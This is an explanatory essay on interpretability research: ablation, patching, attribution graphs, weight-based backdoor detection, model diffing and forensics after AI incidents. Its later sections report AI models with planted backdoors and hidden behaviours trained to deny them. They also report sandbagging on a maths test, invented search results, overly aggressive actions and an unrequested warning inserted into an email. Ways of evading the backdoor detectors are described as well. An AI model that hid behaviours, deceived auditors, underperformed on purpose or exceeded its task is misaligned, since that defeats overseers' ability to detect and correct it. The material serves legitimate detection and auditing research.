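When *a* = 1, both units equal 1 and the output is 2. A probe can read *a* perfectly from either unit. *Ablation* means deleting an activation, usually by setting it to zero. Ablating *h₂* leaves the output at 2, while ablating *h₁* reduces it to 0. The output therefore depends on *h₁* but not on *h₂*, although both units carry the same information.

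When *a* = 3, *h₁* is 3 and the output is 6. In the misrepresentation test, a researcher records that 3 and inserts it as *h₁* while the input is 1. The output becomes 6, as though the input were 3. The explanation "copy the input to *h₁*, then double it" predicts the result of each of these experiments.

In a real network, an activation may never normally be zero, so setting it to zero can do damage unrelated to the missing information. Many researchers therefore replace the activation with its average over many inputs, which they call mean ablation. If the average value of *h₁* is 1, however, mean ablation has no effect on an input of 1, even though the output depends entirely on *h₁*. On an input of 2, it lowers the output from 4 to 2, so researchers have to run the test on a range of inputs.

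Backup paths cause more trouble. Suppose the two units still copy the input, but the output is now:

*output = ReLU(h₁ + h₂) − ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1)*

ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. With an input of 1, the output is ReLU(2) − ReLU(1) = 1. Without *h₁*, the output is ReLU(1) − ReLU(0), which is still 1.

| Experiment, with *a* = 1 | Output of the simple network | Output of the network with a backup |
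|---|---|---|
| No change | 2 | 1 |
| Delete *h₁* | 0 | 1 |
| Delete *h₂* | 2 | 1 |
| Delete both | 0 | 0 |

Someone who deleted one unit at a time would wrongly conclude that neither unit in the second network matters. Deleting units in pairs would reveal the backup, but a network with 1,000 units has almost 500,000 pairs, and a backup could involve three or more units.

In real models the overlap is often partial. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) studied how a small language model completes the sentence "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". One path led from the name to basketball, and another from the words "plays" and "sport" to sports in general. Suppressing the starting point of either path strongly affected the score for "basketball" but affected the other path much less. Because such parallel paths are common, the researchers consider it too strict to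 count a component as part of the mechanism only if the model can't produce the answer without it.

### Patching

Deleting an activation can show that the model needed it, but not which information in it mattered. *Patching* is more specific because it replaces an activation with the matching one from another run. Researchers usually choose two prompts that differ in one respect. The "clean" prompt might ask for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the "corrupted" prompt might name Oakland instead. They can measure the answer as one number by subtracting the model's score for "Sacramento" from its score for "Austin".

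Suppose this difference is 3 on the clean prompt and −1 on the corrupted one. The researcher runs the corrupted prompt again, inserts one activation from the clean run, and gets a difference of 2. The normalised effect is the share of the gap that the patch has closed:

*effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 0.75*

An effect of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean result. The effects of different activations need not add up to 1, so an effect of 0.75 doesn't mean that the activation makes up three quarters of the mechanism. In the network with a backup, suppose the clean input is 1 and gives an output of 1, while the corrupted input is 0 and gives an output of 0. Inserting either the clean *h₁* or the clean *h₂* into the corrupted run gives an output of 1, so each has an effect of 1 and the two effects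 add up to 2. Inserting the corrupted value of just one unit into the clean run changes nothing, because the other unit is enough to produce the output.

The same formula can score a whole circuit, and Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) use it in two ways in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. To measure *faithfulness*, they ablate everything outside the proposed circuit and calculate how much of the model's result remains, so a perfect circuit scores 1. To measure *completeness*, they ablate the circuit itself. The ideal score is then 0, because nothing outside the circuit should be able to produce the result. In the backup network, a proposed circuit containing only *h₁* would score a perfect 1 for faithfulness. It would also score 1 for completeness, the worst result, because *h₂* would take over.

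### Attribution graphs

All of these tests need a hypothesis about which activations to change. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, describe the usual procedure as a cycle in which researchers divide the network into components, propose what each one does, check the proposal by intervention, and revise it if the check fails. Proposals are hard to generate because there are millions of features to choose from. An *attribution graph* is a way to generate them. It maps the features that contributed to one output token on one prompt, with arrows showing their effects on one another. Ameisen and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, build such a graph in four steps and then test it.

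Researchers first build a more readable substitute for part of the model. Each layer of a language model contains attention and a block of neurons that processes the vector at each token. Researchers train a second network, a *cross-layer transcoder*, to imitate these blocks. Like a sparse autoencoder, it uses a few features from a large dictionary, but it predicts a block's output from its input instead of reproducing the activations it receives. "Cross-layer" means that each feature can also contribute to the output of every later block. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, has 30 million features.

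Swapping the neurons for the transcoder gives a *replacement model*, which on its own is a rather poor copy of the original. In a test on an 18-layer research model, the best replacement's next token matched the original's on half of the prompts that remained after the researchers excluded the easiest ones.

The second step fits the replacement to a single prompt. The researchers run the original model on that prompt, measure the transcoder's error at each point, and add a correction called an "error node". They also reuse the original run's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, and the numbers by which the model divided its vectors to rescale them. The replacement then produces exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. This match isn't evidence that the two work in the same way, because the corrections guarantee it.

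Holding these values fixed makes the third step possible, which is to calculate the arrows. The direct effect of one feature on a later one is now a simple multiplication:

*edge = strength of the source feature × weight of its connection to the target*

For example, if a "Texas" feature has a strength of 2 and a connection of 1.5 to a "say Austin" feature, the edge between them is 2 × 1.5 = 3. If a "capital" feature adds 1, and nothing else contributes, the total input to "say Austin" is 4. A feature becomes active when its input passes a threshold. If the attention patterns could also change, the effect of one feature would depend on the others, and the total would not divide up so simply.

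Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the fourth step is pruning. The researchers drop the minus signs and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. They then multiply the shares along every path to the output and add up the paths. Suppose that "Dallas" supplies half of the input to "Texas", and "Texas" supplies 0.4 of the input to the answer "Austin". The path through Texas has a strength of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If "Dallas" also supplies 0.1 directly, its total influence is 0.3. With the shares arranged in a grid *A*, the calculation for all nodes at once is:

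*B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I*

*A²* contains the paths with two edges, *A³* those with three, and so on. *I* is the grid that leaves a vector unchanged. The researchers keep only the nodes and edges that most influence the output. Their standard setting typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes and loses about a fifth of the behaviour explained. The remaining graph is still hard to read, so they label the features by looking at texts that activate them, and group related ones by hand.

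At this point the graph is only a set of predictions. To test them, the researchers change a feature's contribution to the activations in the original model, often by reversing its sign, and check whether later features and the final answer change as predicted. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025), an open-source software library, lets outside researchers build such graphs and run these interventions. Its developers have tested it on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

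### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used the method to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model might work out the state and then its capital, or it might skip the state because it saw "Dallas" and "Austin" together so often in training. The graph showed both a direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin" and the route through "Texas" described earlier, in which "say a capital" features also favour "Austin".

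The researchers settled on their labels and groups before intervening on the real model, and the interventions had the effects that the graph predicts. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas and "say Austin" features weakened, the "say a capital" features barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" but left Texas largely intact. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model named something other than a capital.

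In the more revealing experiment, the researchers first ran a similar prompt about Oakland and found a matching graph, with California in place of Texas and Sacramento in place of Austin. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the model had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, this change should not have produced the capital of California. Similar swaps worked with regions that aren't US states, but some needed a stronger intervention, which suggests that the mechanism is partly specific to states.

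Other graphs revealed steps that were harder to guess. Ameisen and colleagues found that Haiku solves 36 + 59 along parallel paths, one of which works out the last digit while others estimate the size of the sum. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit was still right, and the last digit was what 9 + 9 would give. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly showed the separate paths but did not predict every result.

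A graph can also show that an obvious explanation is incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that, like the one with the chocolate habit described earlier, had learned to exploit the biases of the system that graded it. When they asked it for the best ingredient to put in a soup, it answered "Chocolate". Features for the grader's biases contributed only weakly to this answer. Most of the influence came from a more direct link between recipes and chocolate, which training had apparently built in separately. Still, suppressing the bias features was enough to change the answer to "vegetables".

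These published cases are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for "about a quarter of the prompts" they tried, and even then captured only a small part of what the model was doing. The cases therefore show that certain mechanisms exist in certain contexts, but not how often a new investigation will succeed, especially on a question chosen for its importance to safety rather than because it looked easy to trace.

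### The stand-in objection

The graph describes the replacement model, not the original model that the public uses, as both Anthropic papers acknowledge. The replacement could reach the right answers by different steps, like the two programs that add numbers in different ways.

In one possible example, Ameisen and colleagues traced how the 18-layer model completes the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". Using a transcoder whose features each act on a single layer, they found that features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced one another through several layers. The cross-layer version collapsed this long chain into a few features near the start. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it is wrong if the original model does go back and forth between city and country.

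The researchers also measured the problem more generally by making the same change in the replacement model and the original and comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean they pointed in the same direction. The differences grew considerably over further layers. The researchers also ranked the influence of one feature on another in two ways, by calculating it from the graph and by ablating the first feature in the original model. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.72. The graph's arrows are therefore informative on average, but individual arrows can be badly wrong.

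The best answer to the objection is to rely more on the interventions than on the graph. The real Haiku answered "Sacramento", so the evidence for an intermediate Texas step does not depend on the stand-in having the same structure. But the interventions are coarser than the graphs. The researchers usually change whole groups of features and choose the layer where the change has the greatest effect. They also hold the attention patterns fixed. Their way of intervening guarantees some of the predicted effects on other features, so Lindsey and colleagues put most weight on changes in the model's answer.

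Interventions also can't test what a graph leaves out. Because researchers hold the attention patterns fixed, the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why it moved. After a text that mentions "Aunt Sally", Haiku completes a later "Aunt" with "Sally". The graph traces the answer to the earlier "Sally" but misses the important step, in which attention found that word because it had followed "Aunt" before. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed the model copying the letter B but not how it had recognised 1945 as the right year. For a deliberately garbled request for malicious software, error nodes took up almost the whole graph at the garbled words, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused.

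### Circuits without a transcoder

One way to avoid a stand-in is to build a model that people can read. OpenAI researchers tried this by forcing most of a language model's weights to be zero, which leaves each neuron with only a few connections. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) reports that the circuits for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicts text equally well. Some were simple enough to draw in full on a whiteboard. But a sparse model is still a stand-in for the systems that companies deploy. In a post accompanying the paper, the researchers say that sparse models are extremely expensive to train and run, and that they will probably never be able to train the most advanced models this way.

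Arora and colleagues, most of them at the research lab Transluce, went back to the model's own neurons, which many researchers had given up on as too jumbled to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues had found that transcoders clearly outperformed neurons, but they set weakly active neurons to zero in that comparison. Arora and colleagues instead ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the answer. They also measured each neuron's own activation rather than the output of its block, which mixes the neurons together. This second choice alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

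They tested the approach on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, with sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", which must continue with "does" and not "do". About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on faithfulness and completeness, as good as circuits made from sparse autoencoder features. This means that a fairly small number of neurons account for most of the model's behavior on a given task, though it doesn't show that every neuron has a clear meaning.

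The researchers then repeated the Dallas experiment. Their method picked out 257 neurons, and they selected 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", that matched those in Haiku. Strengthening, weakening or reversing a group changed the model's most likely answer as expected for every group except "state". In most of 50 similar questions, adjusting one "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital. The researchers found much the same steps in another company's model using different units, which is good evidence that Anthropic's transcoder did not create the Texas step.

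Arora and colleagues still use a stand-in to estimate each neuron's effect, a simplified version of the model with fixed attention patterns, though they run the final tests on the original. Their method therefore avoids the transcoder's errors but not the blind spot about attention. Choosing 23 neurons out of 257 by hand also makes the circuit look tidier than it is. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and they have since developed a system that groups and describes the neurons automatically.

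### Long chains of reasoning

Another objection is that an attribution graph explains only one token, while a model that writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers may produce thousands. Lindsey and colleagues say that an experienced person can usually understand the overall picture of a graph in one to two hours. At one hour each, the graphs for 10,000 tokens would take about five years of full-time work. Graphs also grow with the length of the text. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* aims to reduce the manual work, but it limits its claims to short factual prompts on a small model.

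Ayonrinde and Jaburi also see a problem in principle. A model-level explanation covers one pass through the network, but the behaviour people care about comes from a system that runs the network repeatedly. They expect model-level explanations to be insufficient for such systems, much as studying a single bird may not explain how a flock moves.

Researchers can examine a single pass without tracing all the others. Each pass depends only on the weights and the text so far, so they can take that text as given and study the one token where the reasoning starts to look suspicious. Lindsey and colleagues did this with a case in which the model's written calculation was supposed to lead to its answer. The graph for an intermediate value showed that the model had instead started from a target answer and worked backwards to a number that would produce it.

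That reply works when one step is decisive and someone can identify it. If a decision builds up gradually over many pages, the graph for the final token may lead back only to an earlier sentence stating the conclusion, without showing how the model came to write that sentence.

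## What can be learned from the stored weights and the training record?

Unlike an attribution graph, an explanation drawn directly from the weights would also hold for prompts nobody has tried. But researchers have rarely found such an explanation without running the model at some point.

### Circuits read from weights

The classic example is a neuron that detects cars in InceptionV1, the image-recognition network with the curve detectors. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examined the neuron's incoming weights, which form a small grid for each neuron that feeds into it. Each position in a grid corresponds to a position in the image, so the weights showed that the car neuron responds to windows at the top and wheels at the bottom.

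They could do so only because they already knew which neurons detected wheels and windows, so even this classic study of weights depended on activations. Researchers learn what a neuron detects by running the network and either collecting the pictures that activate the neuron most strongly or adjusting a picture until the neuron responds as strongly as possible. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) compare weights to the compiled instructions of a computer program, which make little sense until someone works out what each variable stands for.

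The next layer of InceptionV1 is harder to read because the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs instead of keeping a separate car neuron. This is an early example of superposition. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

Such neurons are typical in language models. Sharkey and colleagues note that attention heads, the units that perform attention, also tend to have several unrelated roles. A further problem is that attention patterns, the connections between tokens, differ from text to text, so the stored weights contain only the rule for making these connections.

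Long paths through a network are also hard to read from weights. Researchers can multiply the weights along each path and add up the results, but this can hide a strong effect. Suppose an input *x* reaches one neuron with a weight of 2 and another with a weight of −2, and a third neuron adds their outputs. The combined weight is 2 − 2 = 0, which suggests *x* has no effect. But if the first two neurons turn negative numbers into zero, the third neuron receives 2 both when *x* is 1 and when *x* is −1. Voss and colleagues found this kind of cancellation in InceptionV1's boundary detectors.

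### What model diffing subtracts

Researchers can avoid explaining a whole network if they only want to know what one stage of training changed. *Model diffing* compares two versions of a model, usually a base model and a fine-tuned version, which a developer has trained further on a smaller, more specialised dataset. *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* (2026) likens this to understanding a large computer program through a series of small changes, or "diffs". Researchers can subtract the weights, the activations or the final scores for each possible next token:

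*ΔW = W(after) − W(before)*

*Δh = h(after) − h(before)*

*Δs = s(after) − s(before)*

Only the weight difference, *ΔW*, can be calculated without an input. To calculate the other differences, researchers have to run both versions of the model on the same text, and the results describe the change on that text.

Differences in the scores are the easiest to turn into behaviour. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) exaggerates them while the model writes:

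*amplified scores = s(after) + α(s(after) − s(before))*

Goodfire, an interpretability company, fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. When asked an unrelated question about a marriage, the model gave a harmful answer about once in 10,000 times. Amplification with α = 0.3 raised the rate to 1 in 30. Amplification makes rare behaviour easier to find, but it can't show how common the behaviour is in normal use. *Diff Mining* (2026) analyses the same score differences over a fixed collection of texts, without changing what the model writes.

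### Reading a backdoor from the weights alone

Two papers from November 2026 come closest to a pure autopsy of the weights. Both look for backdoors, hidden behaviours that a secret trigger phrase switches on. Ordinary testing is likely to miss a backdoor because the tester doesn't know the phrase.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for the trigger. In one example, a small model correctly names capital cities even when the user suggests a wrong answer, but agrees with the user if the prompt starts with "Quartz ledger:". The method measures how strongly the weight changes in the early layers act on each token in the vocabulary. The raw ranking is almost useless, because every fine-tune of the same base model tends to amplify the same tokens. Khilar therefore compares each score with the scores from several clean fine-tunes:

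*z = (score − clean average) / clean standard deviation*

If a token scores 12 and clean fine-tunes average 11 with a standard deviation of 2, its *z* is 0.5. A token that scores 9 against a clean average of 5 and a standard deviation of 1 has a *z* of 4, so it ranks higher. In the example, "ledger" ranked first out of 49,152 tokens. Across 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, the top candidate was always part of the trigger.

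*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) looks for the effect instead. The backdoored models write code that sends web requests to an address ending in ".invalid" instead of ".test". A script summarises the weight changes on one page, listing the tokens they affect most. GPT-6 Astra then reads this page with a short description of what the fine-tuning was meant to change. It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models, described the change correctly each time, and wrongly flagged 7 of 320 clean ones. The page can show that "invalid" has become more likely where "test" belongs, but not which phrase triggers this.

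These results show that weights can contain readable evidence of a specific hidden behaviour, at least in small models with backdoors that came from ordinary training. But the methods are easy to defeat. Bulut found none of the 48 backdoors in adapters, which are small sets of added weights that developers often train instead of changing the whole model. Khilar trained eight models with a penalty on the statistic the method uses. The method missed the trigger in all eight, and the backdoors worked as well as before.

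Khilar also tested whether the readable trace was part of the mechanism by resetting every weight the method examines to its original value. The backdoor still worked 97% of the time. The trace reveals the trigger but not how it works, much as a probe can detect information that the model doesn't use.

Khilar cites cryptographic proofs that, for some kinds of network, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient test of the weights can detect. The proofs assume that the attacker constructs the weights directly, so they may not apply to a backdoor that arises from training on bad examples.

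### Keeping only the largest change

Another approach is to split the weight difference into parts and keep the strongest. A standard technique called singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any grid of numbers as a sum:

*ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …*

Each part measures how far the incoming activation extends along a direction *v*, multiplies the result by a strength σ, and adds that amount to the output along a direction *u*. The parts are ordered from strongest to weakest. Suppose the first part acts only on the first number of an activation, with a strength of 3, and the second only on the second number, with a strength of 1. For the activation (1, 2), the full weight difference adds (3, 2) to the output. Truncation to rank 1 keeps only the strongest part, which adds (3, 0).

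*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), uses truncation to expose behaviours that models have learned to conceal. It tests the method on *AuditBench*, a set of 56 models that Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built to test such methods. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty, and was further trained not to confess it. A longer account, *SVD on weight differences for model auditing*, describes the guess behind the method, which was that the strongest part of each weight change would contain the hidden behaviour and the weaker parts would contain the training to deny it.

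They truncated every weight change, added the results back to the base model, and asked the new model 15 questions inviting it to confess. They then gave the answers to GPT-5, which generated ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. For example, one model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. With its full weight change, it produced a bland answer about hedging too much, but after truncation it produced an admission that it might be too agreeable towards people with certain professional affiliations.

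At least one of the ten guesses was right for 85% to 98% of models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but for only 18% to 38% of those that had learned it from example conversations. This is probably partly because truncation can at best undo the training to deny the behaviour, which won't help much if the model never learned to describe it. Before the training to deny it, the document-trained models confessed 59% of the time and the conversation-trained models 10.5%.

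The results fit the guess about strong and weak parts but don't confirm it. AuditBench also suits the method, because each model has exactly one hidden behaviour. In a test on a model trained to exploit 52 biases in its grader, truncation to rank 1 revealed none of them, and keeping two or three parts revealed three of the biases. The ICML paper also reports that amplifying differences in output scores worked as well as truncation, so an auditor may not need to take the weights apart.

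*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) applies the same decomposition but leaves the model intact. It takes the strongest *u* directions from the weight difference and monitors how closely the activations line up with them as the model runs. If a reading falls outside the range seen so far, the monitor raises an alarm. Across nine backdoor setups, it caught 93% to 100% of triggered requests the first time they appeared, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary ones. The method uses the weights to choose which directions to monitor and an MRI-style reading to detect the behaviour. It needs no examples of the trigger, but it can't raise an alarm until someone uses the trigger.

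### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can also leave traces in a model's activations on text unrelated to the training. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran base and fine-tuned models on 10,000 samples of ordinary text. They recorded the middle layer's activations for the first five tokens of each sample and averaged the differences between the base and fine-tuned models. They translated these averages into words. They also added them to the fine-tuned model's activations as it generated text, to exaggerate whatever the training had introduced.

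One of their models had been trained only on sequences of numbers, which gave it a preference for cats. The activation differences on unrelated text pointed to the words "cat" and "kitty". When the researchers added the difference to the model's activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its reply included a "cozy cat coffee".

The researchers gave these results to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each of 33 test models had learned. After asking the models only five further questions, the agent identified the broad purpose of the training for 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 questions.

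This success may depend on how narrowly the test models were trained. If all the training examples concern cake baking, a model can improve its predictions by always representing baking, even when nobody has mentioned it. To test this explanation, Minder and colleagues replaced each model's activations along the direction of the average difference with those of the base model. Predictions on the training material got worse in all three models they tested. Predictions on ordinary text improved in two of the three, as one would expect if the models had overfitted.

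Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the trace. When half the data was ordinary text, the agents could no longer reliably identify even the topic. The models also sometimes learned the intended facts less well. Training a model to be a general chat assistant, which uses much more varied data, left little or no detectable trace.

Minder and colleagues therefore warn that narrowly trained models may be unrealistic stand-ins for the systems that people use. Researchers like these models because they know what the training taught the model, but narrow training can also make this unusually easy to find. The warning may also apply to the truncation results, which were best on models trained on documents about a single behaviour.

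### The persona features

OpenAI's study of *emergent misalignment* shows what model diffing can explain when researchers know that something has gone wrong. Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice about subjects such as health or car maintenance. After the training on car maintenance, the model suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly.

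To find out what had changed, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, which they had trained on the model's activations. They ran GPT-4o before and after the bad training on 44 prompts that might bring out misaligned behaviour, and calculated how much the average strength of each feature had changed:

*Δfᵢ = average fᵢ(after) − average fᵢ(before)*

The researchers took the 1,000 features that had increased most and tested each one by adding its direction to the original model's activations. Ten features stood out for producing misaligned answers while keeping the text coherent. They then looked at the texts that activated these features most strongly. Several of the features represented morally questionable characters, and they named the most influential one the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed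 misalignment in the fine-tuned versions.

This is stronger evidence than a before-and-after reading, because the researchers showed that the feature can control the behaviour. A plausible explanation for why the damage spreads is that training on bad advice strengthens a general type of character the model had already learned to represent. But the study does not trace how the changed weights activate that character. The method also needs prompts that bring out the behaviour and a way to grade it, so researchers can't use it to discover a problem they don't already know about.

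The feature with the greatest effect had only the tenth-largest increase. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on four open models and found no correlation between how much a feature changed and its effect on behaviour. Some features still had large effects. Strengthening a single feature in Gemma 3 27B made 62% of the model's answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after bad training.

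Sparse autoencoders may not be needed just to describe how a model's behaviour has changed. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) found that a language model comparing outputs did about as well as a method based on autoencoder features.

### From behaviour back to training data

The training record may show where a behaviour came from, but a resemblance between the behaviour and the data is not enough to show that the data caused it. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the misaligned persona features, and found many stories about villains and domination. Training models on these documents did not reliably make them misaligned, but training them on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. The format or the machine-written style apparently mattered as well as the content.

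Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) traces a behaviour that nobody had planted. It studies OLMo 2 7B, an open model whose developers released its training data and the versions from successive stages of training. One stage was direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which the model sees pairs of answers to the same prompt and learns to favour the accepted one over the rejected one. Before DPO, the model usually refused harmful requests that included a formatting instruction, such as a request for false rumours about a competitor in no more than 50 words, but afterwards it often complied. Both versions refused when the formatting instruction was removed.

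The researchers generated 150 harmful requests on which the two versions behaved differently. For each one, they fed both answers through the earlier version, averaged the activations over each answer, and subtracted the refusal from the harmful answer. The average of these differences is the behaviour vector, *b*. They then made a similar vector, *d*, for every pair in the DPO data by subtracting the rejected answer's activations from the accepted one's. The score for each pair is the cosine similarity between the two vectors:

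*score = (b · d) / (‖b‖ ‖d‖)*

For example, if *b* = (1, 0) and *d* = (3, 4), the score is 3 / 5 = 0.6, so the pair pushes the model partly in the direction of the harmful behaviour. The pairs with the highest real scores, just under 0.6, had offensive or sexually explicit prompts. In each pair, the accepted answer complied and the rejected answer refused.

To test whether the high-scoring pairs had caused the behaviour, Goodfire changed the data and repeated the DPO stage. Removing the top 30,000 of the 378,000 pairs reduced harmful responses by 63%, without lowering the scores on tests of mathematics, instruction following and excessive refusal. Swapping the accepted and rejected answers in those pairs reduced harmful responses by 78%, but slightly lowered the mathematics score. Twenty language models had produced the data, and removing everything the worst four had produced reduced harmful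 responses by 84%.

Removing pairs gives cleaner evidence about causes than swapping their labels. If the behaviour becomes less common without certain pairs, those pairs contributed to it. Swapping the labels changes the score in the example from 0.6 to −0.6, so the pair now trains the model towards the opposite response. Thousands of swapped pairs would train the model to refuse, which could reduce harmful responses even if the original pairs hadn't contributed to them. More than a third of the harmful behaviour remained after the removal, so the 30,000 pairs can't be the whole explanation.

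Once the researchers had the behaviour vector, scoring the whole dataset cost about $30 in computing, compared with $320 for an established gradient-based method and $500 for a language model that judged each pair. Those alternatives did better when Goodfire removed only a small number of pairs, but worse when it removed 30,000. Access to training data is a larger practical obstacle than cost, because few developers publish their data and outsiders cannot do this kind of study without it.

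### Why the study usually ends with a run

Most of these studies examine what training left behind, but only two reach their main result without running any text through the model being studied.

| Study | What it examines | Does it run the model under investigation? |
|---|---|---|
| Khilar | Weight differences | No, only the trusted base model |
| Bulut | Weight differences | Not on text, though it tests part of the last layer on single tokens |
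| *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* | Truncated weight differences | Yes, a truncated version, to question it |
| Zhong and Raghunathan | Weight differences, then activations | Yes, to watch for unusual readings |
| Minder and colleagues | Activation differences | Yes, both versions |
| Wang and colleagues | Changes in autoencoder features | Yes, both versions |
| Goodfire | Activations and training data | Yes, and it repeats part of the training |

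The weights determine what a network does with any activation, but not which activations will occur. In the SVD example, the stronger change acts only on the first number of an activation. If that number is always zero for the texts people enter, this change has no effect, while the weaker change may affect every answer. An analyst with only the weights can see that one change is three times as strong as the other, but not which one matters in use.

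Researchers also need inputs to turn a finding about weights into a statement about behaviour. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences* (2025) trains an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe its own changes in plain language, but the model has to run to produce the description. When Khilar's method returns "ledger", an auditor still has to try phrases containing that word to confirm the backdoor exists and find out what it does.

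A static search is most attractive when running an untrusted model seems risky, or when there are too many possible triggers to try. Even then, a few runs may reveal more. Bulut ran the base and fine-tuned models on six ordinary tasks, without the trigger, and listed the tokens that had become more likely. From this list, GPT-6 Astra identified 46 of the 47 backdoored models. It identified 40 from the weights, and the difference could be due to chance. From the list, it also found 41 of the 48 backdoored adapters, all of which the weight analysis had missed.

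## What can be established after a model has misbehaved?

Someone who searches a model's weights may not know what to look for. After an incident, investigators at least know what the model did and usually have a transcript of the steps that led to it, but they still have to find out why the model did it.

### Misalignment or mistake?

The post that defines model forensics, *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, distinguishes two explanations for a harmful action. It could be *misalignment*, where the model knowingly went against the user's wishes, or a *mistake*, where the model did harm without realising it.

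It isn't obvious what it means for a neural network to know something or have a motive. One circuit may produce an action while another represents the same action as wrong, and a belief represented at one token may be absent at the next. The post avoids this problem by defining a motive as a simple factor that helps explain a model's behaviour across many situations. Calling a model lazy, for example, means predicting that it will take more shortcuts when the proper route involves more work. Researchers can test that prediction without deciding whether the model has feelings about work.

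The post lists ten cases in which alarming behaviour turned out to have an innocent explanation. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 invented web search results when the real ones contained planted, defamatory claims about Anthropic. This looked like deception, but the model had taken the claims for a prompt injection (text placed in a document to manipulate it), which it had been trained to ignore. In another, DeepSeek R1 did badly on a maths test after reading a warning about what would happen to models that scored too well. It had often interpreted the warning as an instruction to underperform.

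These ten examples were chosen to make a point, so they can't show how often alarming behaviour is innocent. "Innocent" also covers some serious faults. In one case, Claude Mythos Preview took overly aggressive actions because it gave more weight to finishing the user's task than to the risks. The model wasn't working against the user, but the user would still want it to stop.

### Replaying an incident

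*Model Incrimination* sets out a two-step protocol. Investigators first read the model's written reasoning to form hypotheses about why it acted as it did. The reasoning may be inaccurate, so they don't treat it as proof. They then run counterfactual experiments, changing the prompt or surroundings to see whether the behaviour changes as a hypothesis predicts. Investigators have no known correct account of a model's motives to check their conclusions against, so the paper's standard of evidence is agreement between independent experiments.

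A single rerun is rarely enough, because a model's output is partly random. A model that misbehaves in 13% of runs still has a 6% chance of producing 20 clean runs in a row (0.87²⁰ ≈ 0.06). Someone who saw 20 clean runs after changing the prompt might therefore wrongly conclude that the change had worked. At the same 13% rate, the chance of 100 clean runs in a row is about one in a million.

In long runs, investigators also need to find the step that led to the harmful action. They can restart the model from different points in the transcript and compare how often it goes on to take that action. If it seldom does so from step 50 but usually does from step 60, something between those steps made the action more likely.

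A related set of case studies by Aditya and Gerson, whom Nanda advised, shows how complicated the results can be. They asked Kimi K2.5, an open model, to improve a company's email to investors. One of the files revealed that the company's main client was using its product for mass surveillance in Myanmar. The model added a warning to the email in 65% of runs, but never added one when the researchers replaced the surveillance material with something mundane. Removing only the ethically troubling content reduced the rate to 35%, about three times the effect of any other single change. The rate came close to zero only when they removed several possible motives together.

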